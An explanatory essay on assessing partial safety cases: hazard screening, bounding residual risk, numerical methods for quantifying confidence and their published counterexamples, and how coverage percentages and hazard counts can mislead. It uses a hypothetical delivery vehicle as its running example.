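The selection may still leave out part of the plant. GE-Hitachi's *Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a chapter of the preliminary safety report for its BWRX-300 reactor, covers bounding faults while the reactor is at power and one bounding accident in fuel handling. GE-Hitachi states that fuel pool faults and certain severe accidents that damage the core are currently out of scope, so a reviewer can tell that the chapter does not support a claim about the whole plant. ONR warns that used fuel in ponds has significant hazard potential, so excluding fuel pool faults matters.

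#### Screening

Analysts can screen out a hazard by showing that its risk is below a stated limit. ONR allows them to exclude faults that, even without protective measures, would give a worker less than 0.1 millisieverts of radiation or a person outside the site less than 0.01. It treats doses this low as part of normal operation.

Designers can also screen hazards by frequency. British practice has been to exclude natural hazards from the design basis if they occur less often than about once in 10,000 years, and other faults if they occur less often than about once in 100,000 years. Excluded faults may still need separate analysis as severe accidents.

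Probabilistic risk assessment, which ONR calls probabilistic safety analysis, is meant to model all credible faults. Analysts estimate how often each fault begins, multiply that by the probability that the safety systems fail to stop it, and add up the results. They can screen a fault without modeling the safety systems when it is rare enough to accept even if all those systems failed. *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, likewise covers everything from identifying the events that start accidents to choosing the ones that inform a plant's design.

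Screening saves less work than it might seem to. ONR expects a licensee to justify excluding any fault from the design basis, and says the justification may need as much support as the analysis of an included fault, or more.

### When a prioritised case supports the system-wide claim

These methods all depend on saying something about the hazards that do not get a full analysis. The condition is simple to derive. Let R be an upper bound on the risk that remains, after controls, from the hazards with evidence. Let U be an upper bound on the combined risk from all the other hazards, and let L be the limit for the whole system. The total risk is then no more than R + U, so the system meets the limit if:

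R + U ≤ L

If R + U is greater than L, the system may still be within the limit, but the case has not shown it.

This condition does not include coverage. The delivery company has evidence for about 94 per cent of its estimated risk before controls. That percentage would be the same if the limit were 5, but the vehicle would then fail, because the estimates for H1 to H8 alone total 7. Under the actual limit of 10, H9 and H10 together can add no more than 3 expected serious injuries per million hours, so the verdict depends on these two hazards, which nobody has classified. Even perfect controls on H1 to H4, the biggest hazards, would lower the total by only 1, so the company should spend the next month working on H9 and H10.

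The figure of 6 for H5 to H8 must also be an upper bound. If it is only a best estimate and the true figure is 50 per cent higher, those four hazards contribute 9, the total reaches 10, and nothing is left for H9 and H10.

H10 is a battery fire, so the company may be able to find its missing bound from existing records. Suppose that fleets of similar vehicles have had no more than 0.5 battery fires per million hours, and that a fire in an open street would seriously injure at most two people. H10 then adds at most 1 serious injury per million hours, which leaves 2 for H9.

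H9, radio interference near the airport, is harder because the company has no records. Collecting them through test driving alone would be slow. If serious injuries occur independently at a constant rate, T hours of driving without one give an upper bound of about 3/T on that rate, with 95 per cent confidence. A bound of 2 per million hours would therefore take about 1.5 million hours of driving near the airport without a serious injury. The company would do better to measure the interference and test whether the vehicle stops safely when it loses its signal.

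It might also argue that the vehicle spends little time near the airport. HSE's guidance for explosives sites, *Risk analyses or 'predictive' aspects of comah safety reports*, describes relying on low exposure times alone as poor practice, especially where the short exposure is not inherent to the task. The argument could stop holding if a dispatcher sent the vehicle to the airport more often, even if the vehicle itself stayed the same.

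HSE used a sum of this kind in its studies of Canvey Island, adding up each resident's risk from the hazardous sites that several companies ran nearby. The first study, published in 1978, found the risks unacceptable, and industry agreed to reduce them. The second, in 1981, put them about 20 times lower, partly because of better methods. The highest individual risk of death was then about 3.5 in 100,000 a year, below the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 that HSE now applies to such totals. Critics objected when HSE required no further reduction. HSE replied that it was not tied to any particular number and that its judgement should not automatically apply elsewhere. A total below the limit can therefore support a claim that the risk is tolerable, but somebody still has to decide whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

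### Small hazards and shared causes

A developer who prioritises may overlook small hazards that add up, like the fifty in the Civil Aviation Authority's example. HSA tells its inspectors that lesser accidents are usually more likely than big ones and that their combined risk may be quite high. For example, leaks from small holes may be harmless in general, but HSA warns that a long stretch of vulnerable pipework in a small area could make them a significant risk to people working there.

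If a company screens out m hazards, each with a risk just under a cut-off c, it may ignore a total risk of nearly m × c. If the delivery company ignored every hazard below 0.5 injuries per million hours, six such hazards could use up almost the whole allowance of 3. Which hazards are screened out would also depend on how the company divided them in its log. If it split H3, with 15 expected injuries before controls, into thirty causes of 0.5 each, a cut-off slightly above 0.5 would remove all of them.

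Supporters of prioritising can answer this well by grouping related causes before screening and still counting the screened-out hazards in the total risk. HSE similarly requires operators to account for all contributions to the likelihood of a release when they choose a cut-off. However, small hazards can be counted only if someone has listed them.

Shared causes are a bigger problem, because estimates made one hazard at a time can miss the accidents that hazards cause together. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, a paper for the UK military, warn that common methods often assume that systems fail independently and may therefore underestimate risk. They are concerned with zonal hazards, in which one system endangers another because the two are close together. A small fuel leak and a hot pipe might each look routine, but if the fuel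 can reach the pipe, they are a fire hazard, and this combination destroyed Nimrod XV230.

A company can respond by ranking shared causes as separate hazards. ONR, for instance, expects analysts to consider the loss of electricity, cooling water or compressed air as a fault that could affect several parts of a site at once. Jones and Wilson recommend inspecting an aircraft zone by zone, alongside other methods, since no single method finds every hazard. These steps help, but they take up some of the time that prioritising was supposed to save, because the team has to look closely at components that seem unimportant before it can tell whether they are.

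### Rankings made before the analysis

It is hard to rank hazards before deciding which ones to analyse, because the ranking often depends on the analysis. HSA wants operators to apply their selection criteria early, when they know least about the hazards. Different teams may also disagree about how severe a hazard is.

A team that ranks a minor hazard too high will study it and probably notice the mistake, but it may never look again at a serious hazard that it ranked too low. WorkSafe Western Australia warns operators who reuse earlier studies that a previous team may have screened out hazards based on incorrect assumptions.

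Regulators respond by asking for reasons. HSE does not accept a bare statement that an accident's probability is "judged to be less than 10⁻⁶" if the accident would have particularly severe consequences and involves a component failure, a wrong response by an operator and an unavailable safeguard. HSE's guidance for explosives sites tells companies to describe any assumption that removes a significant event from the representative list. WorkSafe Western Australia also has operators revisit the list of hazards after the safety assessment, when they know more.

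A reviewer can also choose a few low-ranked hazards and ask for a proper analysis of each. If one proves serious, the reviewer has good reason to distrust the rest of the ranking. If none does, that is some evidence for the ranking, though a small sample could easily miss a single bad error.

### Rare catastrophes without frequency data

Ranking by risk is least reliable for accidents that would be disastrous but have never happened, because nobody has a frequency to multiply by the harm. Developers of frontier AI face this problem with many of the harms that concern them most.

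ONR advises that if the frequency of a fault remains significantly uncertain, inspectors may reach a conclusion by focusing on its consequences instead. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, similarly lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard itself where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. HSE requires operators to show that they have taken all necessary measures against rare accidents with severe consequences, but it lets assessors use common sense to neglect incredible events. Its examples include meteor strikes and terrorist activity. Astronomers can estimate how often meteors strike, but past attacks are a poor guide to what people may decide to do in the future.

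Focusing on consequences is a sensible way to decide what to study and what to protect against, but it does not provide the value of U needed for the sum. The earlier bound on H10 assumed a fire in an open street. Suppose a fire in a road tunnel could seriously injure 300 people. Even if H9 added nothing, such fires would have to happen less than once in 100 million hours to stay within the allowance of 3 injuries per million hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from driving records alone, the company would need about 300 million hours without a tunnel fire. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to drive that many hours.

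The company could try to calculate the frequency from the battery's design and from tests of its parts, but the result would depend on assumptions that the tests may not cover. Keeping the vehicle out of tunnels would be easier in this case. The worst fire would then injure two people again, and ordinary fleet records could provide the bound. If a developer can neither limit the harm in this way nor defend a frequency, it cannot assign a value to U, and the sum cannot support the system-wide claim, however much of the known risk the evidence covers.

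## The view that gaps can be handled by stating how much confidence remains

On the third view, a reviewer may accept a safety case with gaps if the developer states how much confidence the top-level claim deserves, and why. The developer can do this even when it cannot bound the risk from a hazard. The delivery company might report 90 per cent confidence that its vehicle causes no more than 10 expected serious injuries per million hours, and leave the reviewer to decide whether 90 per cent is enough.

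The company could also explain its doubts in words instead of giving a percentage. Words are less convenient for someone making a yes-or-no decision, but the percentages have turned out to be hard to trust.

### A separate argument about confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed dividing a safety case into two linked arguments: a safety argument, which covers only the system, its hazards and the measures that control them, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. For example, "the vehicle stops within 20 metres" would belong in the safety argument, and "the engineers followed the test procedure" in the confidence argument. Mixing the two is one reason safety cases grow so long.

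Each link in a safety argument is an assertion that could be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues mark it on the diagram with a small black rectangle, which they call an assurance claim point, and attach a short confidence argument to it. What that argument has to establish depends on the link:

- Between a claim and the claims below it: the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one.
- Between a claim and background information, such as a hazard list: the information is appropriate and free from errors.
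- Between a claim and a piece of evidence: the evidence is trustworthy and suits this particular claim.

For each assertion in the safety argument, the writers give their reasons for believing it and then list the assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that lower justified confidence. For example, engineers may have run a brake test on an older version of the software, or someone may have corrupted the results while copying them. The company can respond by redesigning the vehicle, restricting its use, adding independent evidence to the argument, or collecting more evidence that the test was sound. Some deficits will remain, because engineers could always collect more evidence.

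Hawkins and colleagues want the effort spent on a deficit to reflect its risk. Anyone who wants to justify leaving a deficit in place has to support at least one of two claims: that significant evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or that the safety argument as a whole is not very sensitive to the gap.

The 2011 version of the insulin pump example has five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. One of its assurance claim points concerns the pump's design documents. An argument that relies on these documents may be worthless if they don't describe the real pump, which could happen if, for instance, the word processor corrupted one. The paper treats this deficit as tolerable because nobody has reported such a fault in the software, and because tests of the finished pump would reveal a discrepancy. A patient might also have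 altered the pump. For this possibility, the paper cites the absence of any reports of tampering, and automatic checks that would probably detect it and sound an alarm.

In both cases, the reason about sensitivity is better. A lack of reports may only mean that nobody looked, whereas a test of the finished pump gives a second chance to catch the error.

The delivery company could use the sensitivity reason for H5 to H8 if its estimates are sound, because those hazards would not take the total past the limit even without controls. It can't use that reason for H9 and H10, and if the vehicle has barely driven near the airport, the company can't rely on a lack of counter-evidence either. It could therefore use a confidence argument to record both gaps clearly, but not to justify tolerating them.

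The approach does improve the treatment of the hazard list by giving it its own assurance claim point. Safety case writers have to explain why they believe the list is complete, which many safety cases simply assume. But a large case may have too many links to write a confidence argument for each one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest starting with the most significant arguments about risk reduction, which again raises the problem of ranking hazards before studying them. They left quantifying confidence to "those who believe that quantification can reap further utility".

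### How to calculate confidence

In most numerical methods, an analyst rates each piece of evidence, chooses a rule for combining the ratings, and applies that rule step by step up to the top-level claim. The resulting confidence in that claim depends heavily on the rule chosen.

#### Averages and products

The simplest rule is a weighted average. If the claims about n hazards have confidence ratings c₁ to cₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, then:

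confidence = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose ten hazards have equal weights, nine have a rating of 0.99, and the tenth has no evidence and a rating of 0. The average is 8.91 divided by 10, or about 0.89, which describes the support for a typical hazard. It is high even though the claim about all ten hazards has no support, because that claim is a conjunction and one of its parts is unsupported.

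If the ratings are probabilities and the claims are independent, the probability that all the claims are true is the product of their ratings. For ten claims rated 0.95 each, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, whereas the average is still 0.95.

The probability that all ten claims are true depends heavily on whether the claims are independent. If they all rely on one test rig, and only a fault in that rig could make any of them false, they are true or false together and the probability is 0.95. If at most one of them can be false, the ten doubts of 0.05 add up and the probability is 0.50. A reviewer cannot tell from the individual ratings alone where between 0.50 and 0.95 the probability lies.

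#### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent such dependencies. The analyst draws a diagram in which arrows connect related claims, then supplies the probability of each claim given the ones it depends on. Suppose a brake test is trustworthy with probability 0.9. If it is, the brakes meet their requirement with probability 0.95, and if it isn't, with probability 0.3. The overall probability is:

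0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885

The analyst could connect the same test rig to several claims, so that doubt about the rig affects them all. But the numbers are hard to find. Few companies have data on how often brakes turn out to be adequate after an untrustworthy test, so someone has to guess probabilities like the 0.3.

#### Dempster-Shafer theory

A probability of 0.5 might mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by dividing a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If the company knows nothing about its control for H9, it assigns 0 to belief, 0 to disbelief and 1 to uncertainty. If tests show that the control usually fails, it might assign 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05.

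When two sources concern the same claim, a common rule multiplies their ratings, discards the combinations in which the sources contradict each other, and rescales the rest. Suppose one source has ratings of 0.7 for belief, 0.1 for disbelief and 0.2 for uncertainty, and another has 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The contradictory combinations total 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19, which leaves 0.81. The combinations that support the claim total 0.66, so the new belief is 0.66 / 0.81, or about 0.815, which is higher than the belief from either source alone.

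This is reasonable for two pieces of evidence about one hazard. Evidence about two different hazards needs another rule, and some published methods use an average.

### A NASA study of twelve methods

Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal, later examined the numerical methods with Michael Holloway at NASA. Their paper *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) covers twelve techniques, of which five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one uses weighted averages.

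They first tried to reproduce each technique's published example. Then they altered the example, keeping the original rules and similar weights, and looked for implausible results. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. This doesn't vindicate the other three, because two had no worked example they could reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

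#### Good evidence that hides missing evidence

Six techniques allow good evidence for one claim to mask missing or contrary evidence for the same claim or another. Graydon and Holloway illustrate this with a Dempster-Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues. They extended the technique's published example from two hazards to 21, labelled H1 to H21, which are unrelated to the delivery vehicle's hazards. The top-level claim is that all 21 hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated. Formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, supports the claims about H1 to H20, and a fault analysis and tests support the claim about H21. The technique takes an equally weighted average over the hazards. Ayoub and colleagues call belief "sufficiency" and disbelief "insufficiency".

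| Version of the argument | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Worthless proof for H20 | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating history contradicts the claim about H21 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Worthless proof for H20, with H1 to H19 merged: printed figures | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |
| Worthless proof for H20, with H1 to H19 merged: recalculated | 0.555 | 0.370 | 0.075 |

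In the second row, someone entered the wrong premises into the proof software, so the proof about H20 does not show what it was meant to show. Sufficiency for that hazard falls from 0.8 to 0.05, but sufficiency for the whole system falls only from 0.801 to 0.765. In the third row, H21 has been happening far more often than its stated limit allows, and sufficiency for the whole system falls to 0.777. Ayoub and colleagues give no explicit pass mark, but they reject an argument whose uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. The first three rows all pass that test.

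The same thing happens with a technique by Zeng, Lu and Zhong. In the NASA example, evidence for one of four safety requirements is almost entirely missing, yet the share of belief assigned to "very high" confidence in the system drops only from 0.988 to 0.973. An engineer who sees a good total may not investigate a failed test. Graydon and Holloway consider the total insufficient by itself for judging whether a case has problems, though they stop short of calling this a fatal flaw.

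#### Results that depend on how the list is divided

An engineer can often describe the same dangerous conditions as one hazard or as several. Three of the twelve techniques give substantially different results depending on that choice, even if the system and the evidence stay the same.

In the fourth row of the table, Graydon and Holloway merged H1 to H19 into one hazard, leaving three on the list. They reported that sufficiency fell to 0.079 and that the argument went from acceptable to unacceptable. But they mistakenly divided the sum for three hazards by 21. Dividing by 3, as the technique's formula requires, gives the figures in the last row. The argument would then still pass the apparent test even though one of its three hazards has no sound evidence, so the correction makes the masking look worse. Merging the hazards still has a substantial effect, though a smaller one than reported,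 because it lowers sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.555 without any change in the system.

Their example for Yamamoto's weighted-average technique has no such slip. The technique uses a scale from −2, "strongly unsatisfied", to 2, "strongly satisfied". Nine hazards are rated 2, and the tenth is rated −1 because the responsible engineer thinks it probably isn't mitigated. The average is 1.7. Combining this equally with a rating of 2 for hazard identification gives the system 1.85. If the engineers describe the nine hazards rated 2 as one, the average falls to 0.5 and the system's rating to 1.25.

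A developer could exploit this by splitting highly rated hazards into smaller ones. If the delivery company rated H1 to H4 at 0.99 and the other six hazards at 0, its equally weighted average would be about 0.40. Splitting each of the first four into 25 smaller hazards with the same rating would raise the average to 0.93 without any new tests.

Weighting the hazards by risk would prevent this trick, since splitting a hazard would split its weight too. Graydon and Holloway point out that every published example that assigned weights to hazards used equal ones. But with risk weights, the delivery company's average would be about 0.93, and H9 and H10 would drop out of it, just as they drop out of coverage by estimated risk.

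#### Doubts that grow too fast or barely matter

Multiplying avoids the masking but can be too pessimistic. Graydon and Holloway applied a technique by Cyra and Górski to twenty hazards with good evidence. They were sure about the controls on four, had very high confidence in those on thirteen, and had high confidence in those on the other three. The result was "very low confidence" in the system. They got the same result when they were sure about nineteen hazards and had almost no evidence for the twentieth. A reviewer who saw only the result could not tell ordinary small doubts from a serious gap.

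Other counterexamples concern the hazard list. In a Bayesian technique by Zhao and colleagues, reducing confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from about 90 per cent to 86 per cent. Another technique rates a hazard log by asking whether its checker was independent and whether records of attendance and competence exist, so two engineers whose records show a history of incompetence could still earn a very high rating for their log.

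### What defenders can reply

Graydon and Holloway anticipate the reply that their counterexamples are unusual and that a method may still work well in most cases. They accept that this is possible, but establishing it would require studies of typical analysts and arguments, and they found little evidence of that kind.

Cyra and Górski tested their method on 31 master's students. Its results differed from the students' judgements by about 0.7 to 1.1 steps on a verbal scale, which was close to how much a student's own judgements differed when they assessed the same argument twice. This was encouraging, but the researchers tuned and tested the method on the same data, and students may judge arguments differently from professionals. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but they were judging it from a presentation,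 so their agreement is weak evidence that it works.

A defender might also say that safety decisions require some measure of confidence, and that an imperfect number is better than none. Whether it is better depends on how people use it. An untested calculation does harm if its apparent precision leads a manager to trust it more than an equally untested verbal judgement.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they combined measuring confidence with checking the logic. Assurance 2.0 separates the two. Reviewers can then use probabilities to compare cases that have passed the logical check, for instance when deciding how much evidence a less critical system needs.

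This reply removes much of the masking problem, but it doesn't help a partial safety argument. The delivery company's case fails the logical check, so under these rules nobody should calculate confidence in it for a final decision. On a strict approach, Bloomfield and Rushby would give an unsupported claim a confidence of zero, and the zero would carry through to the top-level claim. Their software lets a developer replace the zero with a higher figure by hand, which may be useful for a draft, but a reviewer should ask to see every such replacement.

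The logical check also does not make the remaining numbers realistic. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that rests on four others, each with confidence 0.99, which gives a product of 0.96. If each of those four rests on four more, and so on, the product falls to about 0.85 after two levels, a little over 0.5 after three and less than 0.08 after four. They admit that the absolute figures may have little direct value, and recommend using them mainly to locate weak points and compare alternatives.

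The same problem appears in the worked example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which covers a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment has seven confidence ratings. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the fragment, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Lower illustrative ratings, including 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three main pieces of evidence, gave a product of 0.2. Adding the doubts (one minus each rating) gave a total above 1, so the guaranteed minimum confidence was zero.

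### More recent methods

Practitioners have been slow to adopt methods for stating how much confidence remains. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees' most common methods were peer review, searching for defeaters, and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and worried that numerical ones would add work, be subjective, and might not be trustworthy. They came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical.

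Diemert and Weber (2025) responded with Certus, a language in which analysts express confidence in words that the software treats as fuzzy ranges. It suggests nine levels, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". The analyst writes out the rule for combining them. One built-in rule takes the lowest rating, which suits a claim about all hazards because a single unsupported hazard then determines the result. Another is roughly an average and would again mask unsupported hazards. Certus does not prevent an analyst from choosing a bad rule, but a reviewer can more easily spot the mistake because the rule is written out.

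The NASA study had also questioned whether anyone could apply these methods to a full-sized case. One technique needed at least 51 diagram elements for each piece of evidence. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated that a case with about 350 elements would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with a Dempster-Shafer method, using sensible default settings. That is manageable if the estimate is right, but about 11 of the 13 hours for Certus come from assuming that each of 132 pieces of evidence takes an average of five minutes to judge. Nobody timed an analyst, and some evidence, such as a long test report, would take far longer.

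Herd, Jessica Kelly and colleagues (2026) address the choice of rule more directly in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They use subjective logic, which is related to Dempster-Shafer theory, and distinguish between combining several pieces of evidence for one claim, which they call fusion, and combining different claims that must all be true. The delivery company could fuse two independent brake tests, because both concern H5, but it should not fuse a brake test with a test of pedestrian detection, because good brakes are not evidence that the vehicle can detect pedestrians in the dark.

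This distinction would have prevented several of the NASA counterexamples, but missing evidence can still hide in the final figure. In subjective logic, r favourable and s unfavourable observations commonly translate into these values:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)
- expected probability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1 and the expected probability is one half, a default that contains no information about the hazard. If nine independent claims each have an expected probability of 0.99 and a tenth has no evidence, the expected probability for all ten is 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.46. A reader might take 0.46 for a weak but genuine estimate, even though the factor of 0.5 is only the default. The company should therefore report the uncertainty for each hazard along with the total.

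Herd and colleagues also let a claim stay conditional on an assumption, such as ice-free roads, until somebody has assessed the assumption. Another method, in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), updates confidence while the system operates. That could be useful for a vehicle on a restricted trial, though the company still has to justify starting the trial.

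### Adding a record of safe operation

Confidence figures are more useful when combined with testing. In a simple model, the probability that a vehicle fails critically on one trip is the probability that it has a dangerous fault multiplied by the probability that the fault causes a failure on that trip. If a safety case gives 0.9 confidence that there is no such fault, and tests show that a faulty vehicle would fail on at most one trip in 100, the probability of a critical failure is at most 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. Without the safety case, the tests would have to establish the one in 1,000 figure, which would take about ten times as many trips.

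Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful version of this idea and is the worst-case analysis used in the bootstrapping argument for aircraft. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete set of probabilities for how often a faulty system fails, and nobody can justify one. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that Strigini and Povyakalo showed the analyst can instead use whichever set gives the worst prediction.

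As in the aircraft model, p is the confidence that there is no dangerous fault, and q is the chance of failure on each trip if there is one. After r trips without a failure, the probability of reaching n trips in total without one is:

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

The analyst chooses the value of q that minimises the probability of reaching n trips without a failure. For p = 0.9, r = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this worst value is about one in 3,800. Such a fault could easily stay hidden for the first thousand trips but would probably appear in the next nine thousand. The probability of reaching 10,000 trips without a failure is then about 0.93. If p is 0.5 instead, it is about 0.60.

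A good record adds to the confidence from a safety case but is a poor substitute for it. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that calculating confidence up through the argument may not easily produce the value of p above 0.9 that the method needs. They expect experts to judge whether the case as a whole deserves 0.9, so the result depends on that judgement however careful the mathematics is.

### Reviewing a confidence figure

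Confidence figures are good for deciding what to work on next. Suppose a case depends on three independent claims with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.43. Raising the weakest claim to 0.9 increases the product to 0.65, while complete certainty about the strongest increases it only to 0.48. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* prioritizes defeaters for investigation partly by how likely each one is to be right, whether it would break the logic of the case, and how much work it would take to resolve. These comparisons can be useful even if the absolute numbers are poor.

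A reviewer who receives a single confidence figure for the whole system can run two tests taken from the NASA counterexamples. The first is to set the support for one important hazard to zero and recalculate. If the figure hardly changes, the method does not adequately account for gaps in the evidence. The second is to merge or split a few hazards without changing the evidence, which should make little difference to the figure. Both tests take a few minutes with suitable software, so a company with nothing to hide should be willing to run them.

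Even a figure that passes both tests leaves out how bad things would be if the claim were false. Suppose the delivery company is 95 per cent confident that its vehicle meets the limit of 10, and expects 7 serious injuries per million hours if it does. If the claim is false because battery fires in tunnels are far more common than anyone thought, the rate might be 1,000. The expected number is then:

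0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 56.65

That is more than five times the limit, despite the 95 per cent confidence. If being wrong meant a rate of 12, the expected number would be 7.25, and the same confidence might be adequate. To choose between these figures, the company needs an upper bound on the harm from H9 and H10, which its case does not provide.

For now, the company's most useful confidence statement would list the known weaknesses of the evidence for H1 to H4, give the basis for the estimates for H5 to H8, and make clear that H9 and H10 have no estimates. It would not include an overall percentage. A reviewer could use it to set limits on a trial or ask for specific tests, but not to accept the claim about the whole vehicle.

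## How much hazard lists and coverage percentages miss

All three views start from the hazard list, so they can all miss a hazard that nobody listed. Measuring how much of the list the evidence covers is also a problem, because a developer can choose between several measures. For the delivery vehicle, these give results from 2.5 to 94 per cent.

### What the percentages measure

The simplest measure is the share of hazards a project has closed in its log. It is useful for tracking progress, but a reviewer should count only the hazards for which the safety case has evidence that the controls work. The delivery company has such evidence for 4 of its 10 hazards, or 40 per cent.

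A second measure weights each hazard by its severity. Suppose the weight is the number of people the worst accident could seriously injure, which is 300 for a battery fire in a road tunnel and 2 for each of the other nine hazards. The four hazards with evidence then account for 8 of the total weight of 318, or 2.5 per cent. If the company keeps the vehicle out of tunnels, the weight of a battery fire falls to 2, and coverage rises to 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent.

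The third measure weights each hazard by its estimated risk. This gives coverage of 90 out of 96, or 94 per cent, leaving out H9 and H10, which are unclassified. If each of those two carried as much risk as H1, they would add 80 to the total, and coverage would fall to 90 out of 176, or 51 per cent. If they add x, coverage is 90 / (96 + x), so 94 per cent is the highest possible value if the other estimates are right. Treating it as a best guess means assuming that H9 and H10 carry no risk.

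It also matters whether the company measures risk before or after controls. Controls reduce the combined risk of H1–H4 to 1, while H5–H8 still contribute 6, as far as anyone has shown. Hazards with evidence account for only a seventh of the remaining classified risk.

| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazards | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Share weighted by severity, tunnels included | 8 / 318 | 2.5% |
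| Share of classified risk before controls | 90 / 96 | 94% |
| The same, if H9 and H10 are each as large as H1 | 90 / 176 | 51% |
| Share of classified risk after controls | 1 / 7 | 14% |

All five figures are correct, and they measure different things. The first indicates how much of the listed work is unfinished. The severity-weighted share helps a reviewer notice that nobody has studied the worst accident, but it ignores how likely that accident is. The shares of risk show where the known danger lies, though only if the estimates are sound, which can't be assumed. Rae, Alexander and McDermid, in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, find insufficient evidence that quantitative risk assessment is generally fit for purpose, and early estimates for the Space Shuttle turned out to be far too low. No coverage percentage can replace comparing the remaining risk with the limit.

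### How to raise a count without changing the vehicle

Splitting well-supported entries raises the percentage of hazards with evidence, just as it raises an average of confidence ratings. So does merging unsupported entries. Suppose the delivery company splits H1 into four causes, each with its own evidence. It now has evidence for 7 of 13 hazards, or 54 per cent. If it instead merges H5 to H8 into one entry called "unusual operating conditions", it has evidence for 4 of 7, or 57 per cent. If it does both, it has evidence for 7 of 10, or 70 per cent, and the list is as long as it was at the start. In every case, the hazards with evidence account for the same 94 per cent of estimated risk.

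Engineers can split one hazard into several without intending to mislead. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared two defence contractors' hazard logs. One contractor had listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications as three hazards, while the other had written "human error". The longer version is probably more useful, since each entry suggests its own remedy, but it counts three times as much in a coverage percentage.

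A team can also lengthen its list with hazards that turn out not to matter. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, therefore measured the proportion of identified hazards that later prove to be real, which they called discrimination. A company that adds forty trivial hazards and quickly closes them all can report over 80 per cent coverage without any work on H5 to H10.

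Hazard counts are most reliable for comparing a project with itself a month earlier, if nobody has rearranged the list since. Differences between two companies' counts partly reflect how each company writes its list.

### Estimating what neither team found

Coverage is the share of listed hazards for which the case has evidence. Completeness is the share of all hazards that are on the list, and Taylor and colleagues pointed out that this too can be a share of the hazards or a share of the actual risk, measured as expected loss. Multiplying coverage by completeness gives the share of all hazards for which the case has evidence. If a list contains 85 per cent of a system's hazards and the case has evidence for 40 per cent of the list, it has evidence for 34 per cent of all the system's hazards.

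Nobody knows how many hazards exist. Biologists have a similar problem counting animals and solve it with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, tag them and let them go. If half the animals in a second catch have tags, the first catch probably included about half the population.

Two teams that search the same system for hazards can use the same reasoning. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of hazards they find, and N₁₂ the number they have in common. The second team found a fraction N₁₂ / N₁ of the first team's hazards. If it found the same fraction of all hazards, the total is:

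N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

In an example from Caseley and colleagues, one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40. The two lists together contain 35 different hazards, so about five are missing from both.

This works only if the teams' successes are independent, which is rare because some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each team finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. On average, each team lists 50 hazards, of which 41 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The two lists together contain 59 hazards, so the formula implies that about two are missing, when 41 are.

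More generally, let p be the first team's chance of finding a given hazard and q the second team's chance. The formula estimates roughly:

N × (average of p) × (average of q) / (average of p × q)

When the hazards that are easier for one team to find are also easier for the other, the denominator is larger than the product of the two averages, so the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be too high if the teams have opposite strengths, or if whoever compares the lists fails to recognise the same hazard under two names.

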